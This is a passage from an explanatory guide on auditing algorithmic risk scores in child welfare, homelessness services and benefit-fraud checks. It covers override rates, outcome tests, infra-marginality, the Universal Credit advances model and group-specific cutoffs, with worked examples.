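
*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) matched more than a million child maltreatment investigations from before and after 121 counties adopted risk-scoring tools. Once investigators had the tools, they confirmed maltreatment less often for Black and Hispanic children but more often for poor children and those at high risk. These effects varied between counties. An auditor who compared only racial groups would have missed the increase for poor children.

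### How staff read the scores

For the first 17 months of the AFST, a software fault fed wrong information into some scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared the score that staff saw with the score they should have seen, in 11,802 reports from before and after the launch. Researchers could not ethically have introduced such errors themselves, but the fault let them test whether staff followed the score blindly.

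When staff saw a score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. They did less well when the score they saw was too high, still screening in 57% of the cases that the software wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 66% of all marked cases.

Staff didn't need to suspect a fault to do this. They heard the caller's account and could open the same county records that the software had misread. If a father's jail record was missing from the score, a worker could still find it. An agency that removed access to those records to save time would lose this protection, even if a human still made every decision.

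De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether staff could catch the errors only because they had learned the job before the tool arrived. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports no evidence that more experienced workers compensated better. It also reports that staff screened in Black and white children at different rates at most scores, and that other factors accounted for the difference, including exposure to the software fault, which was associated with race. An auditor shouldn't adjust for that exposure and then declare the gap explained. If a fault in the county's own software affects one group more, the audit should report the resulting gap.

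In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. A racial gap between scores of 9 and 11 may therefore affect almost nobody, while a small gap at 19 or 20 could affect many decisions. In Allegheny, too, the tool changed decisions most at the top of the scale.

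### Overrides at equal scores

An override is a decision that departs from what the score or its cutoff recommends. The useful figure for an audit is

override rate = cases in which staff depart from the recommendation ÷ all cases with the same score and recommendation

The auditor should calculate the override rate for each group, separating overrides that make the decision harsher from those that make it more lenient. The total rate can be the same for two groups even when staff treat them differently. For example, staff might override 20% of recommendations in each group, but always to spare people in group A an investigation and always to investigate people in group B.

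De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among the Allegheny reports that should have been marked as mandatory, screening rates rose for both races after the launch, slightly more for white children. They saw no sign that staff followed the recommendation more readily when it meant investigating a Black family.

In Kentucky, judges saw a risk score and a recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant without requiring money. According to Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, Alex Albright's 2019 study suggested that judges' decisions with the tool were more racially unequal than both their own earlier decisions and the tool's recommendations. In Allegheny, by contrast, the racial gap was smaller when staff used the tool than for either staff or the tool alone.

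According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, Albright found two causes. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, so more white defendants benefited. Judges also overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Megan Stevenson's Kentucky study also found a difference between counties, but little difference within them. The difference between counties is therefore the better-supported explanation. An auditor can find it only by calculating override rates for each office as well as for the whole state.

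If staff override the tool at different rates for groups with the same scores, that is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove prejudice. A judge may know about a threat to a witness that the score leaves out, and such facts may be more common in one group's cases. Written reasons for each override help auditors judge this, provided staff write them before anyone asks about race. Later outcomes can show whether the overrides were mistakes.

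The definition of a case also affects the override rate. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' data, staff screened out 34% of the cases the software had marked as mandatory. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues reported 21%, but they used corrected scores and the dataset that had overstated how often staff investigated.

### When a fairer score leads to less fair decisions

In 2021, Talia Gillis, Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess used a formal model to show that making a score fairer can make the resulting decisions less fair when a biased person makes the final decision. In their model, leaving group membership out of a prediction can increase the disparity in decisions.

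A simpler calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose staff combine the score with their own estimate of a family's risk:

final estimate = *w* × score + (1 − *w*) × own estimate

Here *w* is the weight that staff give to the score, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they follow it completely. The gap between two groups in the final estimate is then

final gap = *w* × gap in scores + (1 − *w*) × gap in staff's own estimates

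Suppose staff wrongly believe families in group B are 20 points riskier than similar families in group A. The score uses information about group membership and rates group B's families 4 points higher. Staff trust the score and give it a weight of 0.9, leaving 0.1 for their own judgement, so the final gap is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.6 points.

The agency now removes the group information, and similar families in A and B get equal scores. If staff gave the scores the same weight as before, the final gap would fall to 2 points. But they may feel that the tool now misses something important and rely on it less. If they lower the weight to 0.4, the final gap is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 20 = 12 points, more than twice what it was before the change, even though the scores are now equal.

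The result depends on staff changing how they use the score, which they may not do. Staff may also not be biased. If their own estimates were equal for the two groups, removing the gap in scores would remove the final gap however much weight they gave the score. But the example is plausible for child protection because, although the AFST doesn't use race, Rittenhouse and colleagues note that hotline staff can often learn a child's race from the caller or from county records.

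Under the same formula, even an imperfect score can instead make decisions fairer. If staff without a score overestimate one group's risk by 20 points, a score with a gap of 4 points will bring them closer to equal treatment if they give it any weight. Something like this may have happened in Colorado, where Grimon and Mills suggest that low scores led workers to revise their assumptions about low-risk Black children.

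An agency that changes its score can't tell from the new scores alone which of these effects it will get. It could find out by showing staff either the old or the new score for each case, chosen at random, and comparing their decisions.

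## Checking decisions against what happened afterwards

An agency can serve two groups at the same rate and still neglect serious need in one of them, or help one much less than the other. Suppose a county assesses 1,000 people in each of groups A and B and houses 200 from each. Over the next year, 80 of the 800 people in group A who didn't get housing go into hospital, compared with 200 of the 800 in group B. Of the 200 people housed in each group, 20 from A and 40 from B become homeless again. The county housed 20% of each group, but it left more people in danger in group B, and its housing worked less well for the people in B who got it.

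The hospital figures are evidence about need and the returns to homelessness are evidence about benefit, but neither establishes a cause. Group B may have been sicker from the start and so needed more than an equal share of homes, or staff may have been worse at identifying its sickest members. Hospital stays are also a proxy outcome and miss people who avoid hospitals.

### Equal placement and unequal returns in Los Angeles

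LAHSA's *Report and Recommendations of the Ad Hoc Committee on Black People Experiencing Homelessness* (2018) shows that Black people made up 40% of the homeless population in the Los Angeles area in 2017 and 44% of the people in permanent housing programmes. Rapid rehousing found homes for 56% of the Black single adults who enrolled and 55% of the white ones, although Black adults waited slightly longer (70 days against 65). The committee called the proportional placement promising but also reported that racial discrimination kept Black people from renting the homes they wanted.

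It then looked at how many people who left each programme came back to a shelter or street outreach.

| Returned to homelessness after leaving | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive housing, single adults | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| Supportive housing, families | 13.5% | 3.7% |
| Rapid rehousing, single adults | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Rapid rehousing, families | 1.8% | 1.8% |

The return rate for supportive housing covers only people who left it, and Black single adults also left more often than white single adults (28% against 23%). Multiplying the exit and return rates suggests that about 4.0% of all Black residents and 1.7% of all white residents left and returned within a year, a ratio of 2.4, compared with 1.9 among leavers alone. The calculation is rough because the exits and returns cover different years.

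The committee asked researchers to find out more. California Policy Lab's *Report Finds and Explores Anti-Black Racial Inequities in Who Returns to Homelessness* (2021) describes a study of single adults in supportive housing from 2010 to 2019. About 25% of Black residents left and became homeless again, and Black residents were 39% more likely to do so than white residents. The rates are far higher, and the ratio between Black and white residents is smaller, when residents have up to ten years to return to homelessness instead of one.

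The difference fell from 39% to 19% after the researchers adjusted for residents' characteristics, earlier homelessness, type of housing and the particular programme. The part removed by the adjustment could still reflect harm. Some Black residents, particularly women, said that their buildings were unsafe and that managers ignored their complaints. If Black residents are more likely to live in badly run buildings, comparing people within the same programme removes that disadvantage from the result. Staff also described managers enforcing leases in racially discriminatory ways, which could produce a gap within a single building.

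Leaving supportive housing isn't always a failure. Some Black residents saw leaving as a step towards a rent voucher and a more independent home. An auditor should therefore count only people who became homeless after leaving, as both studies did.

### Return rates and benefit

A high return rate doesn't prove that a service did little for people, because they might have fared even worse without it. *Assessing Heterogeneity in Homelessness Risk and Housing First Supports' Effectiveness by Race* (Schachner, Painter and Schmidt, 2025) compared supportive housing with a stay in an emergency shelter, using 254,061 periods of service for 155,558 adults in Los Angeles County from 2013 to 2019. Black adults who got supportive housing were 17 percentage points less likely to return for more services than Black adults who stayed in a shelter. For white adults, the difference was 12 points.

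Those differences are 30% and 26% of the shelter rates, which implies that roughly 40% of Black adults and 34% of white adults came back after supportive housing, compared with about 57% and 46% after a shelter stay. So Black adults did worse than white adults in supportive housing but also appeared to gain more from it. An auditor who reported only one of these comparisons would give a misleading account of who the programme serves well.

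The 17- and 12-point figures probably overstate the benefit to both groups, because they are unadjusted and caseworkers don't assign people to supportive housing at random. People leaving shelters also had much longer to return before the data ended, since completed stays lasted about 50 days on average in a shelter and 800 days or more in supportive housing.

Blackwell and Santillano (2023), in *Do time-limited subsidy programs reduce homelessness for single adults?*, made a stricter comparison for temporary rent subsidies, the type of help that rapid rehousing provides. They followed 3,677 participants in Los Angeles for four years, alongside 29,843 people who became homeless at about the same time but didn't enrol in a long-term housing programme. Participants were better off at the start. For example, 23% had earnings, compared with 7% of the comparison group. The researchers therefore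 weighted the comparison group so that it matched the participants on all 49 recorded characteristics.

Enrolment cut later use of shelters, outreach and similar services from 38.4% to 29.2%. The relative reduction was 30.6% for Latino participants and 19.1% for Black participants, a statistically significant difference. The two groups had moved into subsidised homes at almost the same rate (63.8% and 62.5%), so an audit that checked only move-ins would have found equal service.

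Blackwell and Santillano mention discrimination by landlords as a possible reason. If that is the reason, the discrimination must have happened mostly after people moved in, perhaps when the subsidy ended and they had to keep the lease or find another. Their weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as whether a participant had a supportive sister. As a check, they compared participants only with people who had reported finding somewhere to live, and the overall reduction was still 7.4 points.

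One study found the smallest benefits among Black participants, whereas Schachner and colleagues found that rapid rehousing was associated with larger reductions for older Black adults than for older white adults. The studies differ in age range, outcome and comparison group. The subsidy study is stronger for this question because it covered four years for every participant and used records from six county agencies.

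### Improvement and shortfall

Even if auditors knew exactly how each service would affect each person, that wouldn't settle which group an agency had favoured. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues, 2022) compares two reasonable measures. Improvement is how much better people do than they would have with the service that suits them least. Shortfall, which the paper calls regret, is how much worse they do than they would have with the service that suits them best.

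For any person,

improvement + shortfall = outcome with the best service − outcome with the worst service

The right-hand side is the person's range, which the agency can't change by moving people between services. Suppose members of group A have a 40% chance of staying housed with their worst service and an 80% chance with their best, while for members of group B the chances are 50% and 70%. The range is 40 points for A and 20 for B. Here are three possible results, in percentage points.

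| Allocation | A's improvement | B's improvement | A's shortfall | B's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal improvement | 15 | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| Equal shortfall | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Neither | 25 | 15 | 15 | 5 |

If the groups improve equally, A must end up 20 points further than B from its best outcome, and if they fall short equally, A must improve by 20 points more. Improvement and shortfall can both be equal across the groups only when the groups have the same average range. In the last row, A does better on improvement and B does better on shortfall, so each group could cite a figure as evidence that the agency favours the other.

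Mashiat and colleagues tested this on 3,375 households that received emergency shelter, rapid rehousing or transitional housing (a longer stay with intensive support) in an American metropolitan area. An earlier study had used records from 2007 to 2014 to predict each household's chance of becoming homeless again under each service. On average, the gap between a household's highest and lowest predicted chance was 7 percentage points for households without children and 4 for those with children. Under the services that caseworkers actually assigned, households with children improved by 1.3 points less than households without children, but their shortfall was also 1.6 points smaller. Black men improved by 2 points more than white men, and their shortfall was 0.9 points larger.

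These differences are small, and they are between predictions, not observed outcomes. The predictions depend on the assumption that caseworkers had no unrecorded reasons for assigning a service that also affected how the household fared. Picking the highest and lowest of three uncertain predictions can also exaggerate the range. The arithmetic is correct regardless of the quality of the data, though, so an auditor who reports unequal benefit has to state the baseline. Improvement is the better measure of what a service did for people. Shortfall is more useful to an agency deciding which kind of housing to build next, because it shows who is not getting the help that would suit them best.

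### When equal outcomes are out of reach

Jo, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems*, show why equal service rates and equal outcomes across whole groups rarely go together. Suppose that without housing 60% of group A and 40% of group B would be doing well in two years' time. If the agency serves both groups at the same rate, their outcomes will be equal only if

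20 points = service rate × (average benefit to the people served in B − average benefit to the people served in A)

With a service rate of 50%, housing would have to help B's members by 40 points more than A's. With a rate of 10%, it would have to help them by 200 points more. That is impossible, so a small programme can't cancel a large difference in people's circumstances before they applied.

Jo and colleagues also show that ranking people by a perfectly calibrated vulnerability score will usually leave outcomes unequal, because the score doesn't measure how much each person would gain from a home. Taking group membership into account could narrow the gap, but the law usually forbids it. Unequal outcomes across whole groups therefore don't prove that an agency allocated homes unfairly. The agency has far more power to change differences in how much the same service helps the people who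 receive it, such as the one in the Los Angeles subsidy study.

### The outcome test for investigations

When an agency checks benefit claims for fraud or error, auditors can compare how often its checks find something:

hit rate = checks that find a problem ÷ all checks

An outcome test compares groups by hit rate, the share of checks that find something wrong. If officials are too quick to suspect group B, they will check its members on weaker grounds, and more of those checks will find nothing. A lower hit rate for B therefore looks like evidence of bias.

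The test has a well-known flaw, which statisticians call infra-marginality. Suppose an agency estimates risk accurately and checks everyone whose risk of a wrong claim is above 30%, whatever their group.

| 100 claimants in each group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Below the cutoff, at 10% risk | 90 | 80 |
| Above the cutoff | 10, at 80% risk | 20, at 40% risk |
| Problems that checks find | 8 | 8 |
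| Hit rate | 80% | 40% |

Group B's hit rate is half of group A's, even though the agency applied the same cutoff to everyone. The cutoff sets the minimum risk at which someone is checked, while the hit rate is an average over everyone checked, including people far above the cutoff.

The same flaw in comparing hit rates can also hide bias. Suppose the agency checks members of group A only above 50% risk and members of group B above 30%. In group A, it checks ten people at 60% risk and does not check others at 40%. In group B, it checks ten people at 80% risk and ten at 40%. The hit rate is 60% in both groups, but people at 40% risk are checked only if they belong to group B.

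A better test compares the two groups' hit rates among people just above the cutoff, or among people with the same score. If the agency uses one cutoff and its scores mean the same thing in both groups, these rates should be about equal. But there may be few such people (the table has nobody near 30%), and when officials choose cases by instinct, there are no scores to compare.

One cutoff also doesn't guarantee an equal burden. In the table, the agency checks 2 of the 83 honest claimants in A (2.4%) and 12 of the 84 in B (14.3%), so an honest person in B is about six times as likely to face a check. Whether the agency can justify that difference depends on how intrusive the check is and whether the risk estimates are reliable.

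### People nobody checked

To calculate that last figure, the auditor has to know how many unchecked people were honest, and agencies don't normally find that out. Their files record results only for the people they checked. A model trained on those files has the same gap. If officials rarely checked the self-employed, the model has little chance of learning how often the self-employed make wrong claims.

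An agency can fill the gap by drawing a random sample of claimants, regardless of their scores, and checking them all the same way. In this invented example, it checks 1,000 people from each group and then looks up which of them the tool would have flagged.

| Random sample of 1,000 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a wrong claim | 50 | 50 |
| Of those, flagged by the tool | 30 (60%) | 30 (60%) |
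| Honest people | 950 | 950 |
| Of those, flagged by the tool | 57 (6%) | 114 (12%) |

The tool catches wrong claims equally well in both groups but flags twice as many honest people in B. The sample gives a fairly precise estimate of how often honest people are flagged, because it contains many of them. The estimate for missed cases is much less precise, because each group has only 50 wrong claims. The 95% interval around the 60% runs from about 46% to 74%.

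Investigators should not know which cases were randomly selected, or they may investigate them less thoroughly. The random sample also subjects people to checks without any reason to suspect them, so a short request for a document is easier to defend than a home visit.

When the decision is who gets help, such as housing, an auditor can find out what happened to people who didn't get a home, but random checks can't show how they would have fared with one. To find this out when 60 people share a score and there are 20 homes, the county could choose among them by lottery and later compare those who won with those who lost, separately for each group. Gathering enough people for a useful comparison would take several years of lotteries.

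People can also disappear from the records after they get help. In the Los Angeles data, someone who left a programme and now sleeps in a car that no outreach worker has visited appears to be still housed. Schachner and colleagues suggest that Hispanic adults may avoid services because of their immigration status or distrust of institutions, so their fairly low return rate may understate how many are homeless. The researchers also dropped 28,288 records that didn't show where people went. An auditor could draw a random sample of people who left and try hard to find them.

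### Sweden and Amsterdam

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a risk model to choose which parents to investigate over payments for staying home with a sick child. In 2024 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analysed records of people the agency had investigated in 2017, some chosen by the model and some at random. They found that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without a degree, including many who had done nothing wrong. It was also poor at finding men and high earners who had made wrong claims. The second finding depended on the random checks, because people a model misses rarely appear among the cases it selects. The data were seven years old by then, so they are weaker evidence about later versions of the model.

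Amsterdam tried to correct for bias before it started using Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications to decide which ones investigators should examine. An early version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, so the developers reweighted the training data. When the city tried the reweighted model on live applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. It was also no better than caseworkers at choosing cases, and the city abandoned it, according to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. A correction that works on old cases may fail on new ones, so an agency has to repeat the outcome checks after launch.

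### The Universal Credit advances model

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays advances to people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people. A model scores each request for the risk of fraud, and staff review those it rates as high risk. DWP's first findings on fairness became public only after campaigners at the Public Law Project obtained an internal analysis through a freedom of information request, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, though DWP saw no immediate concerns of unfair treatment. A parliamentary committee then criticised the department for not doing enough to understand the impact of machine learning, and DWP agreed to publish its analysis,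 according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025, when the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. It compares groups by the share of requests that the model rates as high risk and by the hit rate, which is the share of those high-risk requests that staff go on to refuse.

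DWP regards the result as good when the model's flagging rate and the staff's refusal rate among those flagged move in the same direction. They did so for couples, people who reported an illness, and claimants under 35. The model flagged claimants under 35 more often than those aged 35 to 44, and staff refused a larger share of those flagged. The model also flagged people in other age groups more often, but staff refused a smaller share of them. The document contradicts itself on non-UK nationals. It first reports that the model flagged them more often than UK nationals and that staff refused them about as often, but later reports that staff refused them less often. DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination but promised to retrain the model.

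The flaw in the outcome test also affects this reasoning. In the example with one cutoff, the agency checked B twice as often and found problems half as often, so the pattern DWP found among some age groups doesn't prove that the model treated them differently. Matching rates don't show that the model is fair either, because they don't reveal what share of a group's honest people it flagged, which matters most to an honest claimant.

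DWP could check its model's decisions against outcomes, because it sends staff a random control group of requests along with the high-risk ones, but neither of its two fairness measures uses that group. It reports that the model is about three times as effective at finding risky requests as random selection. Even so, most of the people flagged could be honest. For example, if staff found fraud in 7% of random requests, they would find it in 21% of the flagged ones, and the other 79% of people flagged would be honest.

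The assessment also covers only one characteristic protected by equality law, age, because too few flagged claimants had answered the optional equality questions for DWP to test others, such as race and sex. DWP counts a disparity as notable only if the ratio between two groups' flagging rates falls outside 0.80 to 1.25. If the model flagged 5% of the comparison group and 6% of another group of 300,000 people, the ratio of 1.2 would not count as notable, although it would mean 3,000 extra referrals.

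Later assessments of the model disagree. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, describes consistent and statistically significant bias in the model and disparities in other tools that DWP was piloting. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which oversees the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, closed its inquiry without further action, according to its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). It was satisfied that the model doesn't use nationality as a risk factor and that EU citizens with protected rights face no increased risk of disadvantage.

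That reassurance is hard to assess because it relies partly on classified information. Leaving nationality out of a model doesn't prevent unequal results, since other details of a claim can vary with nationality. DWP itself found that the model flagged non-UK nationals more often. EU citizens may fare better than other non-UK nationals, but the published figures don't separate them.

### Whether a human decision is enough

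DWP calls human review the "ultimate safeguard" because a member of staff always decides whether to refuse an advance. Staff don't see a risk score and aren't told that the model sent them the case, and random cases are mixed in with the rest. This should reduce the tendency of fraud examiners to rely too much on a risk score. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) describes that tendency as a predictable feature of decisions under pressure.

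Even careful staff will pass on a disparity in who gets flagged, however. For honest claimants,

share wrongly refused = share the model flags × share of those whom staff refuse

Suppose a model flags 10% of honest people in group A and 20% in group B. Staff review everyone flagged and wrongly refuse 5% of the honest people they review in each group, which is 0.5% of all honest people in A and 1% in B. Human review has prevented 95% of the wrongful refusals that refusing everyone flagged would have caused, but honest people in B are still twice as likely as those in A to be wrongly refused. To remove the disparity, staff would have to wrongly refuse only 2.5% of the honest people they review in B, and they have no reason to take more care with B if they don't know about the model's bias.

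Staff also can't undo the delay that a check causes. DWP reports a median delay of one day, compared with automatic approval, for requests that the model flags and staff approve. That is short, but a median doesn't show the longest waits, and people ask for advances because they have run out of money. Staff can't correct the model's omissions either, because they see the risky requests it lets through only if those turn up in the random group.

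More seriously, DWP uses staff decisions to judge the model, counting a refusal as proof that the model was right to flag the request. If staff are too quick to refuse foreign claimants, or if those claimants struggle to produce a document in time, the hit rate for foreigners will rise and the model will look fairer. Because staff review is the safeguard against wrong flags, it can't also be the only way to measure whether the model makes them.

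Evidence from other services suggests that human review varies too much for an agency to assume it corrects errors. Hotline staff in Allegheny County caught many of the faulty scores they saw, while hospital doctors who reviewed patients picked by predicted cost did little to correct the racial gap. To check its own staff, a benefits agency could take a random sample of refusals and approvals and have experienced reviewers decide them again, without seeing the original decisions and with time to contact the claimants. It could then compare the rate of wrongful refusals in each group of claimants. Counting successful appeals would be cheaper but less reliable, because it would miss wrongful refusals of people who don't know they can appeal or can't write the letter.

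## Reporting the finding and choosing a remedy

Suppose a county assessed 1,000 people in each of two groups last year, and housed 23% of those in group A and 18% of those in group B. These rates don't support the claim that the county's algorithm discriminates, as a newspaper might report, or that staff follow the same rules for everyone, as the county might reply. The auditor has to describe the gap accurately, without claiming more than the evidence supports, and then help the agency decide what to change.

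### Wording the finding

The model sentences below use invented figures. Each gives the people counted and the margin of error.

| Finding | Model sentence | What the auditor can't add |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | "In 2025 the county housed 23% of the people it assessed in group A and 18% in group B, a gap of 5 percentage points (95% interval 1.5 to 8.5)." | That the tool or the staff caused the gap, or that the groups had equal need |
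| Gap at equal scores | "Among people with high scores, the county housed 50% in group A and 40% in group B, a gap of 10 points (1.2 to 18.8)." | That these people had equal need, or that staff were prejudiced |
| Gap after adjustment | "Among people with the same veteran status, the gap was 3 points (−0.5 to 6.5), so we can't tell whether a gap remains." | That the rule favouring veterans is fair |
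| Effect of the tool | "Chance decided which cases had a score. The gap was 2 points smaller in cases with one (0.3 to 3.7)." | That the tool would do the same elsewhere, or without staff |

Without a trial, the last sentence needs a condition: "The gap fell by 2 points after the county introduced the tool. This is the tool's effect only if nothing else changed the gap at the same time."

Published audits often claim far more than their evidence supports. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 audits of hiring tools from 44 reports published under a New York City law. One audit used only test data, not real applicants, and its dashboard marked every result green. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit apparently didn't give the number of applicants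 in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown.

Some information on race or sex was missing in 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assuming that everyone of unknown group belonged to the group in question:

lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (known members + unknown)

highest possible rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (known members + unknown)

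If a tool selects 40 of 100 women and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown, the true selection rate for women could be anywhere from 27%, if all 50 are women who were rejected, to 60%, if all 50 are women who were selected. If missing applicants could all belong to any one group in this way, 70% of the published ratios between groups could be below four-fifths. This assumption is extreme, because the same people can't all belong to every group at once. When the researchers assumed instead that missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%. An auditor should print such a range beside the rate, because readers will otherwise take the rate as exact.

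### From the pattern to a remedy

| Pattern | Likely location | Next check | Remedy to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal scores, equal treatment at each score | The tool's questions, data or predicted outcome, or a real difference in need | Compare need among people with the same score, using a measure the tool doesn't predict | Change the predicted outcome or the questions |
| Equal scores, unequal referral | Eligibility rules, missing documents, lost contact or overrides | Compare referral rates by certificate status and by office, and read the reasons for overrides | Help with documents, more attempts to reach people, rules for overrides |
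| Gap only in the fallback assessment | Its questions, the choice of who takes it, or the steps after it | Compare who takes it, how well its scores track outcomes and who enrols at each score | Better records, a redesigned questionnaire, or a change to the later step |
| Gap at intake | Contact channels, language or screening questions | Compare callers with an outside population and review calls that ended early | Outreach, interpreters, more ways to apply |
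| Equal totals, unequal steps | Two or more steps with opposite effects | Calculate the ratio between the groups at every step | Change the unfair steps together |

The middle row applies to much of the gap in Allegheny County, where replacing the main model would not have changed the fallback questionnaire.

When unequal rates at two steps offset each other, fixing only one step can create a gap in who gets help. Suppose group A's rate is 0.8 times group B's at assessment and 1.25 times B's at referral, so their overall rates are equal. If the agency fixes only the assessment, A's overall rate becomes 1.25 times B's. The agency still has reason to fix both problems, but it should expect the new gap and plan for it.

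### What is known about the remedies

Good evidence supports changing the predicted outcome when the original one is a poor proxy. In the hospital study, a model that predicted chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. That result came from past records, so an agency that makes such a change still has to check who enrols.

*Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of outreach conducted with Johnson County, Kansas. The county used a model to find people at risk of returning to jail among those who had left jail within the past three years and had some history of mental health needs. Random selection determined who could receive extra outreach from the county's mobile crisis team, which at first meant a phone call and then a knock on the door.

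In the highest-risk group, outreach raised the share who used the county's mental health services by 10.8 percentage points, from 16% (p = 0.002). Arrests fell by 6 points (p = 0.10), and new jail bookings fell by 3.7 points from 51%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The paper gives the size of this group as 1,009 in its text but 508 in its table, and the standard errors fit the smaller number. The pandemic also reduced jail bookings and forced the team to replace visits with letters.

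The trial is good evidence that contacting people can get more of them into a service. It doesn't show that outreach narrows a gap between groups, because the results are broken down by level of risk, not by race. If group A's members have more stable phone numbers, a phone campaign could even widen the gap. An agency with a gap at intake should choose channels that reach the group it is missing and then count who responds.

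Better data can help people with few records, such as patients of free clinics that keep no files. It can also raise the scores of whichever group the new records cover best, so the auditor should compare scores before and after adding the records.

The case for helping people get the documents they need rests mostly on reasoning. An agency could measure how many more people get housing as a result by offering the help first in some randomly chosen offices.

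A rule for overrides should require staff to write down a reason and a supervisor to review it. Banning overrides would be riskier, since hotline staff in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores only because they could override them. If one office overrides the tool far more often for one group, managers can review that office's cases first.

Adding capacity is the remedy agencies like least, because it costs the most. It is also the only one that can help group B without taking places from group A. But the extra places don't automatically go to the people a service has neglected, and they don't help anyone who never reaches the waiting list.

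### Group-specific cutoffs

An agency can also leave the scores alone and use a different cutoff for each group. The usual aim is to equalise recall, which is the share of people in need whom the programme selects:

recall = people in need whom the programme selects ÷ everyone in need

Suppose a programme has 100 places, and 100 people in each of groups A and B will have a mental health crisis within a year. With the same cutoff for both groups, the programme selects 60 people from A, of whom 45 will have a crisis, and 40 people from B, of whom 30 will. Recall is 45% in A and 30% in B. The agency then raises A's cutoff to remove 15 people, 8 of whom will have a crisis, and lowers B's to add 15 people, 7 of whom will. Recall is then 37% in both groups.

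After the swap, 74 of the 100 people selected will have a crisis, compared with 75 before. The programme's accuracy falls only slightly because the people swapped are all near the cutoff and have similar risks.

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) tested this method in four settings (*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*). They set the cutoffs using one period's records and applied them to a later period.

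| Setting | What the model predicts | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | A return to jail | White and non-white people |
| San Jose, California | A serious housing safety violation | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| El Salvador | Dropping out of school | Students who are old for their grade and others |
| DonorsChoose, a charity website | A classroom request that goes unfunded | Schools with more and less poverty |

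With a single cutoff, recall was 50% higher for white people in Johnson County, and the disparity reached 250% in El Salvador. Separate cutoffs greatly reduced these disparities. Precision, the share of those selected who went on to have the predicted outcome, changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any setting. Results for Hispanic people in Johnson County varied more from period to period, probably because they made up only about 11% of the people scored.

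This is strong evidence against the common assumption that fairness requires a large loss of accuracy. But the study used past records, so nobody received or lost a service because of the new cutoffs. The later Kansas trial did not test the cutoffs either, although the researchers planned to use them when the county put the system into regular use. The method also equalises recall only for the recorded outcome, and a return to jail is a doubtful proxy for needing mental health care.

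The ethical objection to separate cutoffs is that two people with the same score get different treatment because of their group. Suppose Ruth is in group A and has a score of 8, and a man in group B has a 7. If A's cutoff is 9 and B's is 7, he gets a home and she doesn't. She could reasonably ask why her group should count against her when the county scored her as being at greater risk.

A single cutoff can also treat people unequally. Rodolfa and colleagues argue that when a programme cannot help everyone in need, people in need should have an equal chance of help whatever their group. If the tool understates risk in group B, the man's 7 may represent at least as much risk as Ruth's 8, and a lower cutoff for B corrects the error.

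I find that reply convincing only when the score understates B's need. If a score of 7 reflects the same need in both groups, equalising recall can require the agency to pass over someone it knows to be at higher risk. The auditor should therefore check calibration against a good measure of need before recommending separate cutoffs. If the tool is miscalibrated and the agency can change it, correcting the score is better than using separate cutoffs, because everyone then faces the same one.

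The legal objection depends on the country and the groups. American courts allow a government to treat people differently by race only for a compelling reason and by narrowly tailored means, so a public agency that set a lower housing cutoff for Black applicants would probably lose in court. It could not defend the cutoff just by showing that unequal treatment already exists. But racial groups were compared in only one of the four settings, and the objection is much weaker when a city inspects more buildings in poor neighbourhoods. An American agency that finds a racial gap can look for a cause that it may lawfully address, such as thin records or a lack of documents.

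### Correcting a vendor's scores

Many agencies buy their tools and can't change the model, so they can only adjust its scores. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six such adjustments on early-warning systems, which colleges use to find students at risk of not finishing their programmes. Advisers contact the students the system flags.

The researchers had records of 168,550 students at a public college in Ontario, Canada. They couldn't experiment on the vendor's system, so they built a replica of the same general type and treated it as closed. They tested the adjustments on 42,138 students whose records they had not used to build the replica.

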